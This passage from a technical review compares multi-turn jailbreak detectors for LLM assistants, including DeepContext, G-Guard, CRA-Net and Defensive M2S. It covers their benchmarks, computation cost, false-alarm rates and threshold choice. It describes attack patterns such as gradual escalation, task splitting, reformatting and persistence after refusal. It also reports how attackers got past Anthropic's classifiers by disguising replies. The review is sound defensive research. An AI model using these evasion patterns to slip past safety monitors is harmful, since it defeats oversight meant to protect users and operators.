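The mean missed almost every long attack, as expected when a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token text. Attention pooling did little better until the researchers trained it on long texts, which made training 22 times as expensive. MultiMax found nearly all the long attacks but flagged more harmless texts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless texts. Each extra head adds another maximum that a stray token can raise, but the number of heads may not be the only reason for the false alarms, since MultiMax results varied a lot between training runs.

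Attention within rolling windows seems to be the best compromise for long texts. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. Text outside a window can't dilute that window's average, and a single odd token affects the average less than it would affect a maximum over all tokens.

McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging scores worked better than taking the maximum, while Kramár and colleagues found nearly the opposite on long texts. The results are compatible, because averaging suits evidence that is spread over a short conversation, while a maximum or a window suits a small harmful passage in a very long text. Kramár and colleagues also found that plain attention pooling did slightly better than MultiMax on ordinary classification tasks, where the training and test texts were similar.

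None of the pooling rules solved the multi-turn test, in which conversations begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. The exponential average missed only 5.4% of the attacks but flagged three-quarters of the hard negatives, so it mostly failed to distinguish the two. Training the attention probe on long texts almost eliminated its misses on long attacks but lowered its miss rate on multi-turn attacks by less than seven percentage points, so length alone does not explain why multi-turn attacks are hard to detect.

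The training data could be the cause, since only 41 of the 3,175 training examples that Kramár and colleagues list were multi-turn attacks. With more of them, the probes might have learned to use whatever the model represents about how a conversation develops. The percentages for hard negatives are also consistent with a set of 61 conversations, in which case 3.3% is two false alarms and 11.5% is seven.

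### When the turn scores are identical

The earlier request to "drop the last line" of a sample message removes a signature in one conversation and, in the other, the line that marks the message as an exercise. If the turn-level classifier gives both lines the same low score, every turn score in the two conversations is the same, so any rule that uses only those scores must give both conversations the same verdict.

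Sudden insertions don't have this problem, because one message is harmful by itself. Taking the maximum score works well for them, as long as the classifier makes very few mistakes per turn. An accumulating rule suits persistence after a refusal, since the user keeps making requests that look at least somewhat suspicious. Corll's bonus for near-identical messages may also help, although it compares messages with one another and so uses more than the separate turn scores.

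CUSUM can detect gradual escalation if the later requests look worse than the earlier ones when read alone, because their scores rise. The scores show no such trend when every request seems innocuous by itself, as in the collections where Corll's rule caught nothing. A legitimising frame can also hide the escalation by making each request look respectable.

Detecting task splitting and reformatting requires a model that relates the turns to one another, because every turn in such an attack can score near zero. If Hu and colleagues reported their conversation module's recall on the reformatting attacks, readers could see whether it can do this.

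They could also measure how much of the module's advantage a better rule would remove by training their turn encoder to score single messages, combining the scores with the maximum and with CUSUM, and comparing recall at the full detector's FPR of 2.8%. The module adds 16.5 points of recall over mean pooling, but this may overstate the value of relating turns because harmless turns weaken mean pooling more than they weaken the other two rules.

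## How do detectors with a running memory compare?

CUSUM carries a single number from one turn to the next. A detector can instead carry a vector of learned features and update it after each message, without reprocessing the earlier text. Albrethsen and colleagues built DeepContext this way. Other researchers have tried keeping a graph of what the user has asked about, a few measured signals, or a shortened transcript.

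### How DeepContext updates its memory

When a message arrives, DeepContext uses a fine-tuned BERT encoder to compute a vector for each token. It then combines these vectors by attentive pooling into one vector $e_t$ of 1,024 numbers, so words typical of jailbreaks can count for more than other words.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then merges $e_t$ with $h_{t-1}$, the state it kept from the previous turn:

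$$z_t = \sigma(W_z e_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r e_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W e_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$ are set during training. The function $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $z_t$ controls how much of the old state the candidate replaces.

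Suppose one entry of the state rises to 0.8 when the user in the bank conversation asks for a sample message, and each of the next 20 messages produces a candidate value of 0 for that entry. If the update gate stays at 0.1, the entry falls to about 0.10. If the gate stays at 0.01, the entry is still about 0.65. The GRU can therefore retain information for a long time, but only if training has made the gate stay near 0 during the later messages.

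DeepContext stacks three GRU layers, each with a state of 2,048 numbers. It computes the risk score from the state and the current message together:

$$p_t = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([\phi(h_t);\, e_t])\big).$$

Here $\phi$ converts the state into a longer vector, the semicolon joins the two vectors end to end, and MLP is a small feed-forward network. The direct path for $e_t$ is meant to catch sudden insertions, because it lets a harmful message reach the classifier even if the update gate lets little of it into the state. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of single prompts with no history, DeepContext caught all the harmful prompts with a precision of 0.95. Albrethsen and colleagues didn't test a version without the direct path, so they can't say how much it contributes.

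They trained DeepContext for one pass over 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious, with the focal loss

$$-(1-q)^2 \log q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. The extra factor is 0.01 when $q = 0.9$ and 0.25 when $q = 0.5$, so training concentrates on the conversations that the detector finds hard.

### What a fixed-size state can lose

The GRU compresses earlier messages into its state before later messages show which details matter. If the user asks the assistant to "drop the last line" of a sample, a detector with attention can look back at the sample to find that line. DeepContext can use the line only if its state already contains that information. According to the paper's equations, DeepContext encodes only the user's messages, although the example transcript also shows scores for the assistant's replies. If DeepContext doesn't encode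 the reply containing the sample, its state won't include the line.

A GRU has no fixed limit on the number of turns it can process. Hu and colleagues' detector discards everything before the last 24 turns, but a claim about a staff course in turn 1 could still influence DeepContext's score at turn 60. The GRU also suits live warning, because each score uses only the messages so far and each update needs only the current state and the new message.

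### The test on 1,010 conversations

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks (35 from each of six collections) and 800 harmless conversations (200 from each of four collections). The table shows six of the ten detectors they compared. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | FPR | Mean turns to detection |
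|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.0% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3.1% | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3.4% | 5.73 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.8% | 3.12 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.8% | 8.00 |

Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano raised false alarms at about the same rate as DeepContext but caught far fewer attacks. DeepContext's recall was at least 23 points higher, a large lead given its standard error of about 2.6 points on 210 jailbreaks. The sample is too small for firm conclusions about individual kinds of attack. A recall of 83% on the 35 conversations from one collection would have a standard error of more than 6 points.

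The test doesn't show that the memory produced DeepContext's lead, because Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext for this task and used the other detectors as released. They didn't train a version that scores each message with the same encoder but no GRU, so the test has no counterpart to Hu and colleagues' mean-pooling version, which showed how well a detector could do from training alone.

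DeepContext may also recognise the sources of the test conversations. Every source in the test has a single label, as in Hu and colleagues' test. A third of the test jailbreaks and a quarter of the harmless conversations come from collections that also supplied training data, although Albrethsen and colleagues made sure the test conversations themselves were new. The public collections they list account for only about 39% of the training data. The rest is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it for overlap or repeat the training.

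Conversation length could also help DeepContext distinguish jailbreaks from harmless conversations. The jailbreaks have a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations a median of 4, and a GRU can easily learn to count turns. The harmless conversations are general chats, instructions and function calls, in which the model uses other software. They don't seem to include close imitations of attacks, so the FPR of 3.5% is weak evidence of how often DeepContext would flag the fraud trainer. Albrethsen and colleagues mention some false alarms on complex function calls. Their commercial interest in DeepContext makes an independent test more important.

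### Why Qwen3Guard looks faster

Qwen3Guard's lower mean covers only the 76 or so jailbreaks it caught, while DeepContext's covers about 174. Suppose DeepContext caught the same 76 conversations just as quickly. Its average on the other 98 would then be

$$\frac{174 \times 4.24 - 76 \times 3.12}{98} \approx 5.1 \text{ turns}.$$

DeepContext would look slower overall only because it also caught 98 attacks that Qwen3Guard missed. Azure Prompt Shield's mean of 8.00 also depends on which attacks it caught, since it comes from only about 23 conversations, which may have been long.

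A fairer comparison would use only the jailbreaks that both detectors caught, or plot the share of all jailbreaks that each detector had caught by each turn. Both detectors should also have the same false positive rate (FPR), because an operator can make any detector flag conversations earlier by lowering its threshold.

### A graph of questions and entities

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, which stores the conversation as a graph. Software extracts the entities in each user message, such as people, organisations and objects, and the relations between them. Each entity becomes a node, and the message becomes a node linked to the entities it mentions. G-Guard then merges this graph with the graph of the earlier messages, so if turns 1 and 9 both mention the same bank, they connect through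 the same node. A graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbours, classifies the latest message as harmful or benign.

G-Guard also retrieves a similar question that is already labeled harmful or benign. It converts each message to a vector, combines the vectors by attention pooling, and picks the labeled single-message question whose vector is closest to the result. It adds this question to the graph as a node that begins "It is harmful" or "It is benign". The more similar this node is to the latest message, the stronger the link between them. For the bank conversation, the retrieved question might be a plain request for a fraudulent message.

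When the graph grows too large, G-Guard uses the same attention weights to prune it, keeping the entities linked to the messages with the highest weights. An entity pruned at one turn can return at a later one, so G-Guard doesn't have to make a permanent choice about what to remember. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can remove evidence when the intent is spread over many turns.

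For the tests, they expanded 400 questions from HarmBench and JailbreakBench into 1,515 multi-turn questions, and 600 questions written by ChatGPT into 3,000. The second set has five questions for each original, so the totals probably count individual messages rather than conversations.

| Test data | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Recall with retrieval | Precision with retrieval |
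|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 53% | 76% | 79% | 75% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 80% | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The HarmBench result is nearly meaningless. Every detector's accuracy there equals its recall, so the test set appears to contain only harmful questions, and a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. On JailbreakBench, a guard that flagged nothing scored 50%, and the graph without retrieval did barely better.

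Most of the improvement on JailbreakBench therefore comes from retrieval, and that result may reflect data leakage. The retrieval database contains questions from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, and Huang and colleagues built the test by expanding questions from the same kinds of source. They don't describe removing the original of a test question from the database. If it is still there, G-Guard could retrieve the question that the conversation disguises, along with its label. A real attacker's goal wouldn't normally be in the database as a labelled question.

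All the multi-turn questions also come from one attack generator, ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful goal through people and things connected to it. This suits G-Guard, which is built around entities. It might do much worse when a user persists after a refusal or asks for a series of small edits, because those messages can mention almost no entities. Huang and colleagues say that G-Guard's effectiveness against unseen attack types is uncertain.

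### Three signals of accumulating risk

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls its approach the Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) framework. It measures three things after every turn:

$$S_1 = 1 - \cos(\epsilon_0, \epsilon_t), \qquad S_2 = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}, \qquad S_3 = -\text{slope of refusals}.$$

$S_1$ measures how far the conversation has moved from its stated purpose, by comparing embeddings of that purpose ($\epsilon_0$) and of a summary of the conversation so far ($\epsilon_t$). $S_2$ measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place $k$, where $a_k$ is the share of a fixed list of attributes that the assistant has disclosed, and $w_k$ is larger for more sensitive ones. Squaring $a_k$ makes the last few details count for more than the first few. $S_3$ is positive when the assistant refuses less often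 than it did a few turns earlier.

It would be hard to distinguish the trainer from the fraudster in the bank conversation using these signals. The assistant reveals nothing sensitive about any person and may never refuse, so $S_2$ and $S_3$ could stay flat. $S_1$ could rise by the same amount for both.

The simplest version rescales $S_1$ and $S_3$, then adds the signals with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The researchers tested it on synthetic conversations with eight user turns each. Every attack had a harmless counterpart on the same subject, which removes length as a clue. The weighted sum reached an AUC of 0.598, little better than guessing.

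They therefore trained a two-layer GRU called CRA-Net. At each turn it receives eight numbers, including the three signals, the length of the reply and the position of the turn. DeepContext's GRU receives a representation of the message instead. CRA-Net can learn how the signals develop together, but it cannot distinguish differently worded messages that produce the same eight numbers.

CRA-Net's AUC was 0.993 on 240 test conversations. It fell to 0.829 after the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the templates behind the conversations and repeated the whole experiment. They take the drop as a measure of how much CRA-Net had relied on repeated wording. Another version, trained so that its state would not reveal the family of attack, had an AUC of 0.919 on both data sets. These differences may partly reflect unstable training, since a version without the penalty against learning length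 scored 0.881 on the original data and 0.931 on the paraphrased data.

CRA-Net generalised poorly to kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. When the researchers left one attack family out of training and tested on it, the AUC in the original data was 1.000 for attacks that wear down refusals, 0.447 for split tasks, and 0.000 for attempts to assemble private information. An AUC of zero means that every harmless conversation scored higher than every attack. The harmless counterparts in that last family were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software detected more names in them than in the attacks, which used invented people. With five attack families instead of three, the average AUC on a left-out family was 0.628.

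The most encouraging test used 750 attack conversations from CoSafe and 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns. Although trained only on synthetic data, CRA-Net reached an AUC of 0.919, or 0.929 in the family-penalised version. However, each class came from a single source, so other differences between CoSafe and ShareGPT could account for some of this performance. The scores ranked the conversations fairly well, but the threshold chosen on synthetic data didn't transfer. At that threshold, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations.

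Another threshold result looks too good. The paper reports that at a threshold of 0.492, the family-penalised version caught every synthetic attack in a five-family test and flagged none of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, and it calls this result deployment-ready. The same table gives a recall of 90% and an FPR of 100% at a threshold of 0.476. Raising the threshold can't increase recall for the same model on the same test, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run or data set. Even if the FPRs are right, lowering the threshold by just 0.016 would make the detector go from flagging no benign conversations to flagging all of them, which leaves an operator almost no margin.

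The researchers also tested two general guards that read the full transcript and were not trained on this data. A small version of Qwen3Guard did better than CRA-Net, with an AUC of 0.992 on the five-family synthetic test and 0.997 on the CoSafe and ShareGPT conversations. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.996 on the synthetic test but only 0.695 on CoSafe and ShareGPT, well below CRA-Net. Since Qwen3Guard was more accurate on the researchers' own tests, the main case for CRA-Net is that it is small and can score the conversation after every turn.

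### Compressing the dialogue before a guard reads it

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) uses an ordinary guard model but gives it less text. The method deletes the assistant's replies and combines the user's messages into one list, formatted with hyphens, numbers or Python-like code. M2S stands for "multi-turn to single-turn", a technique that researchers first used to turn multi-turn attacks into single prompts. Kim fine-tuned three guards on 779 conversations and tested them on 2,037 attack conversations from SafeDialBench. The table gives average recall over three training runs, in percent.

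| Guard | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Compression shortens the input by about 95%, from 3,231 tokens to 173 for Qwen3Guard with hyphens. But it lowered recall in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Qwen3Guard with hyphens, the combination Kim's main result depends on.

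That result is hard to explain by what the compression removes. Hyphens and numbers preserve the same messages in the same order, yet recall was 93.8% with hyphens and 33.6% with numbers. Kim suggests that each guard works better with particular formats. The training runs may also differ in other ways, because Qwen3Guard's hyphen runs used different random seeds from all the others. Qwen3Guard's recall on full conversations was exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while Llama Guard's ranged from 65.8% to 91.5%. Fine-tuning with different seeds rarely gives identical results, so the Qwen3Guard baseline needs checking before anyone relies on the 39-point gain.

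The SafeDialBench test has no harmless conversations, so a guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Kim reports false alarms only for Llama Guard, on a separate set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. With hyphens, it caught 98.0% of the attacks and flagged one harmless conversation (1.1%). It caught only about 24% on SafeDialBench, so its success on the small set didn't carry over to that test.

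Deleting the assistant's replies also removes evidence. The user messages alone can show a request to "drop the last line", but not what the line was. They also don't show whether the assistant refused or complied, so they aren't enough to apply a label that counts only successful jailbreaks. Kim lists the missing replies as a limitation.

### Guards that read the assistant's reply

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews jailbreak guards and tests several on the same attacks. It defines session-level guards as those that follow the dialogue across turns, and includes versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner because they read the assistant's output as well as the user's input. None of them has a recurrent memory like DeepContext's. The table shows how often two multi-turn attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

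| Guard | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | 10.7% | 95% |

GuardReasoner more than halved ActorAttack's success rate, while Llama Guard barely changed it. Most of these attacks failed even without a guard, so a low success rate in this column is partly due to Llama 3's own refusals.

None of the three guards helped against X-Teaming. The ActorAttack prompts were fixed in advance, but X-Teaming adjusts its approach as it goes and can keep trying until something works. DeepContext, G-Guard, CRA-Net and Defensive M2S were all tested on prepared conversations, so the results may overstate how well these detectors would do against an attacker who adapts to them.

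Wang and colleagues also found that the versions that read replies raised fewer false alarms. On harmless prompts that look harmful, WildGuard's false positive rate was above 10% when it read only the prompt and below 5% when it also read the reply. The improvement must come from the reply rather than from conversation history, as they suggest, because these were single prompts with no earlier turns. A harmless answer is good evidence that an alarming question was harmless, and a detector that drops the replies, as Defensive M2S does, loses this evidence.

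### The results side by side

The next table includes Hu and colleagues' detector for comparison.

| Design | What it keeps from earlier turns | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext (Albrethsen and colleagues) | GRU state, updated from message vectors | 210 jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations | F1 0.84 |
| G-Guard (Huang and colleagues) | Graph of messages and entities, pruned when large | Questions expanded from JailbreakBench | Accuracy 76% |
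| CRA-Net (*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*) | GRU state, updated from eight numbers a turn | 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 ShareGPT conversations | AUC 0.919; recall 20.7% at the preset threshold |
| Defensive M2S with Qwen3Guard (Kim) | List of the user's messages | 2,037 SafeDialBench attacks | Recall 93.8%; no FPR |
| GuardReasoner (Wang and colleagues) | Text of the user's input and the assistant's reply | 600 ActorAttack prompts | Attack success cut from 22.7% to 10.7% |
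| Hierarchical detector (Hu and colleagues) | Turn and token vectors for the last 24 turns | 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations | F1 0.939 |

Readers can't rank these designs from the last column because the measures differ. Even the two F1 scores come from tests with different shares of jailbreaks, 21% for DeepContext and 42% for the hierarchical detector. The tests also vary greatly in difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 36% of the jailbreaks in DeepContext's test, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly in CRA-Net's. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better guard, so the difference probably comes mostly from the conversations and how the researchers scored them.

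Running every detector on one existing test wouldn't make the comparison fully fair, because the detectors' training data overlap with the tests. For example, DeepContext trained on 30,674 conversations from XGuard and 2,034 from SafeDialBench, and Hu and colleagues' test appears to include jailbreaks from both collections. A fair comparison would need new conversations from sources that none of the developers had used.

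## What does each design cost in computation and false alarms?

Hu and colleagues chose the hierarchical design mainly to save computation, but they report no latency. The only measure of computation they calculate is the number of token pairs a flat model would compare. The other operation counts here are estimates calculated from the model's published dimensions, and they are only a rough guide to how long each design takes to run on a real chip.

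### One verdict on a full conversation

The detector accepts at most 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. At that length, each token in a flat encoder attends to all 6,144, which makes 37.7 million pairs in every layer. The turn encoder compares tokens only within a turn, so it has $24 \times 256^2$ pairs, or 1.57 million, a 24-fold reduction.

But attention is only part of the work. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, a standard layer needs about

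$$24d^2 + 4nd$$

operations per token, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector and $n$ is the number of tokens it attends to. The first term covers the matrix multiplications, with $8d^2$ for the queries, keys, values and attention output and $16d^2$ for the feed-forward network. The second covers attention itself. For $d = 768$:

| Operations | Flat encoder | Turns encoded separately |
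|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications, per token and layer | 14.2 million | 14.2 million |
| Attention, per token and layer | 18.9 million | 0.8 million |
| Whole conversation, 12 layers | 2.44 trillion | 1.10 trillion |

Separating the turns removes nearly all of the encoder's attention computation but none of its other computation, so the encoder's total work falls by a factor of 2.2 rather than 24. The conversation module then adds about 0.06 trillion operations. Around 95% of these convert the 6,144 token vectors into keys and values for cross-attention, a step each of the four layers repeats with its own matrices. Self-attention over 25 vectors takes almost no computation. With the module included, total computation falls by a factor of about 2.1.

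For a single verdict on an ordinary conversation, the hierarchical detector saves almost no computation. The average test conversation has 9.3 turns and about 1,960 tokens, for which a flat encoder would need roughly 0.48 trillion operations. The hierarchical detector would need about 0.45 trillion because it pads every turn to 256 tokens. It would save more on very long conversations. If both encoders processed 102 full turns, the length of the longest test conversation, the turn encoder would do about one-sixth of the flat encoder's work.

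### Scoring again after every turn

Live monitoring changes the comparison. In a two-way flat encoder, a new message can change the vector of every earlier token, so the encoder has to reprocess the whole conversation each time. If the conversation grows from one turn to 24 and the encoder scores it at every step, the total per layer is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{24} 256t\,\big(24d^2 + 4 \cdot 256t \cdot d\big),$$

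which comes to 24.9 trillion operations over 12 layers. The turn encoder can process each turn once and store the result, for a total of 1.10 trillion. This is a saving of about 23-fold.

The conversation module must still run at every step. If the software also stores the keys and values for cross-attention, the module adds about 0.09 trillion operations over the whole conversation, and the overall saving is 21-fold. If the software recomputes them at each step, the saving falls to 13-fold. An operator who scores only the user's messages would need half as many verdicts, which roughly halves the encoder's advantage.

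Flat models can also save work by caching if they are causal, meaning each token attends only to earlier ones, as guard models built on chat models usually are. A new message leaves the earlier tokens' vectors unchanged, so the software can reuse their keys and values. A causal flat model the same size as the turn encoder would need about 1.74 trillion operations for all 24 scores, only 1.6 times as many as the turn encoder. Caching therefore accounts for a factor of about 14 in the 23-fold saving, and separating the turns accounts for a factor of 1.6. Real guards would need slightly more computation if they place their instructions after the conversation and have to process them again for each score.

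One practical advantage of the hierarchy over a causal cache is that when the window moves past turn 24, the detector can drop the oldest turn without changing the stored encodings of the others. In a causal model, the vectors of later tokens already contain information from the dropped turn, so the software must either recompute them or keep using vectors that reflect deleted text.

The hierarchical detector also needs less memory than the causal model. It can store one vector of 768 numbers for each token, or about 9 megabytes for a full conversation at two bytes a number. The causal model stores a key and a value for each token in each of 12 layers, or about 226 megabytes. The difference matters to an operator with thousands of conversations open at once. Albrethsen and colleagues' DeepContext needs far less than either, since its three recurrent layers keep 6,144 numbers for the entire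 conversation.

### The effect of model size

The turn encoder has 278 million parameters, while the Llama model in Hu and colleagues' comparison has 70 billion, about 250 times as many. The difference in computation is larger because roughly 190 million of the encoder's parameters are in its token embedding table, which is used only for lookups. Each parameter used in multiplication takes two operations per token, so the encoder needs about 0.17 billion operations per token and Llama needs about 140 billion, roughly 800 times as many.

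The detector needs far less computation than a large general model because it is small. Its hierarchy contributes very little to this gap. A flat encoder of the same size would also need about 350 times fewer operations than Llama, even on a full 6,144-token conversation.

Probes need even less computation, since they reuse activations that the assistant has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The turn encoder falls between them, needing nearly 500 times as much computation as the probe. But only someone who runs the assistant has its activations, so a security company that filters traffic to other companies' assistants normally needs a separate model.

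*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) reuses another part of the assistant, a small extra layer in some recent language models that drafts the next few tokens for the main model to check. The keys and values for this layer are already in memory. The method appends one to five learned vectors to the text, runs the drafting layer on them, and trains a linear classifier on the output. On a test of whether a user's request contradicts the operator's instructions, one learned vector gave 91.3% accuracy with the largest model, compared with 93.5% for a MultiMax probe and 81.7% for a simple probe on the last token.

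Their comparison of computation somewhat favours the new method. They count the work of running MultiMax over a whole text, but a live system could update each maximum as tokens arrive, without revisiting earlier tokens. They also compare formulas rather than measured running times, and none of their four tasks is multi-turn jailbreak detection.

### Measured delays

Albrethsen and colleagues timed DeepContext and nine other detectors. The local models ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip.

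| Detector | Average time per turn |
|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 and a DeBERTa classifier | 4 ms |
| DeepContext | 19 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 64 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 125 ms |
| Cloud guardrails from Microsoft, Google and Amazon | 77 to 235 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 317 ms |

The times for cloud services such as GPT-5 nano include some network delay. Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, the three large guard models that ran locally, took 43 to 125 milliseconds, which few users would notice before a reply that takes seconds to generate. Yet Albrethsen and colleagues call these delays prohibitive. In their discussion, they also give Granite Guardian's average as 1,430 milliseconds instead of 125 and don't explain the difference. DeepContext is about 7 times as fast as Granite Guardian by the lower figure and about 75 times as fast by the higher one.

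DeepContext also took 19 milliseconds on a T4, a much weaker chip than the A100. The A100 should have been faster if computation were the bottleneck, so most of the delay probably comes from fixed overheads such as starting each operation. For the same reason, the hierarchical detector's operation count may not be a good predictor of its latency. On a CPU, DeepContext took 474 milliseconds.

Rule-based detectors can run on cheaper hardware. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that translates each conversation into a record of simple facts and checks it against ten rules about the order of events. It processed 17,913 turns in 246.8 seconds on an Apple laptop processor, an average of 13.8 milliseconds a turn. But four processes shared the work, so a single turn may have taken closer to 55 milliseconds. Processing time grows in proportion to the number of turns.

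### A million conversations

Suppose an operator handles a million conversations and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. At the error rates Hu and colleagues report, the detector would catch 921 attacks and raise about 28,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. If a person spent two minutes on each flagged conversation, the review would take more than 960 hours.

Precision was 95.9% in the paper because jailbreaks made up 42% of the test. For a share of jailbreaks $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

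$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

| Share of jailbreaks | Precision at 92.1% recall and 2.8% FPR |
|---|---|
| 42% (the test set) | 96% |
| 8% | 74% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

The true share of conversations that are multi-turn jailbreaks is uncertain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict harmful behaviour, estimates from two published collections of chats that roughly 8% of queries in real use are malicious. Multi-turn jailbreaks must be much rarer, because that figure covers every kind of malicious query and most of those are presumably single requests, so 8% is best treated as an upper limit. At a share of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, a thirtieth of its present value, for half the alarms to be correct.

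*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem in a related task, detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI system that uses software tools. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of hard negatives, so its precision depended heavily on how many hard negatives the traffic contained. Likewise, a bank's fraud-training department could see a false-alarm rate far above the 2.8% in Hu and colleagues' test, while a homework assistant could see a lower one.

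One remedy is to check fewer conversations. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against fraud, recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions because attacks are more common there. Suppose a topic filter keeps 50,000 of the million conversations, including all 1,000 jailbreaks. If the detector's FPR stayed at 2.8%, its precision would rise from 3% to 40%. But harmless conversations on risky topics are harder to classify. If the FPR among them were 10%, precision would be 16%.

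### Choosing the threshold

Hu and colleagues report results at a threshold of 0.5, which is unlikely to suit an operator with rare attacks. If a missed attack costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the operator should flag a conversation when its real probability $q$ of being a jailbreak satisfies

$$q > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the operator should flag any conversation with more than about a 2% probability of jailbreak intent.

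The detector's score isn't this probability, because jailbreaks make up 49% of its training data. Even a perfectly calibrated detector, one for which 90% of the conversations scoring 0.9 are jailbreaks, is calibrated only for that mixture. To adjust for a real share of 0.1%, the operator has to multiply the odds $p/(1-p)$ by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.001/0.999}{0.49/0.51}.$$

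A score of 0.9 then means about a 0.9% chance that the conversation is a jailbreak. The 2% cut-off corresponds to a score of about 0.95, and the chance exceeds 50% only above 0.999. Few detectors can reliably distinguish 0.999 from 0.99, so an operator should check the threshold on real traffic. Hu and colleagues leave calibration to future work.

Developers at the large laboratories consider false alarms when they choose thresholds. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates on their validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They therefore accept some mistakes on harmless questions about cybersecurity but almost none on unrelated requests. The same policy may not suit someone who trains staff to spot fraud, because their legitimate questions can resemble attacks.

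Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. On Anthropic's real traffic, one of these systems refused 0.038% and another 0.073%, so WildChat was only a rough guide. A detector can also do worse than its target. In the study of hijacked agents, the researchers set a recurrent detector's threshold to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% in the test.

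### Cheap detectors that call stronger ones

In a cascade, a cheap detector scores everything and sends a small share to a more expensive one. If the first costs $c_1$ per conversation, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $s$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + s\,c_2.$$

The first detector, which uses little compute, can raise many false alarms without bothering users because its alarms only trigger a second check. McKenzie and colleagues recommend their probes for this role. The probes miss most high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%, but they catch far more at 20 to 40%. However, passing on 20% of harmless traffic would send about 200,000 of the million conversations to the second stage, so the choice of first detector still matters.

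Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe such a system in detail. Its classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it by disguising replies so that they made sense only alongside the prompt. An exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation, caught some of these attacks but used 50% more computation. The team then built two cascades to reduce the computation needed.

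| System | Relative computation | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

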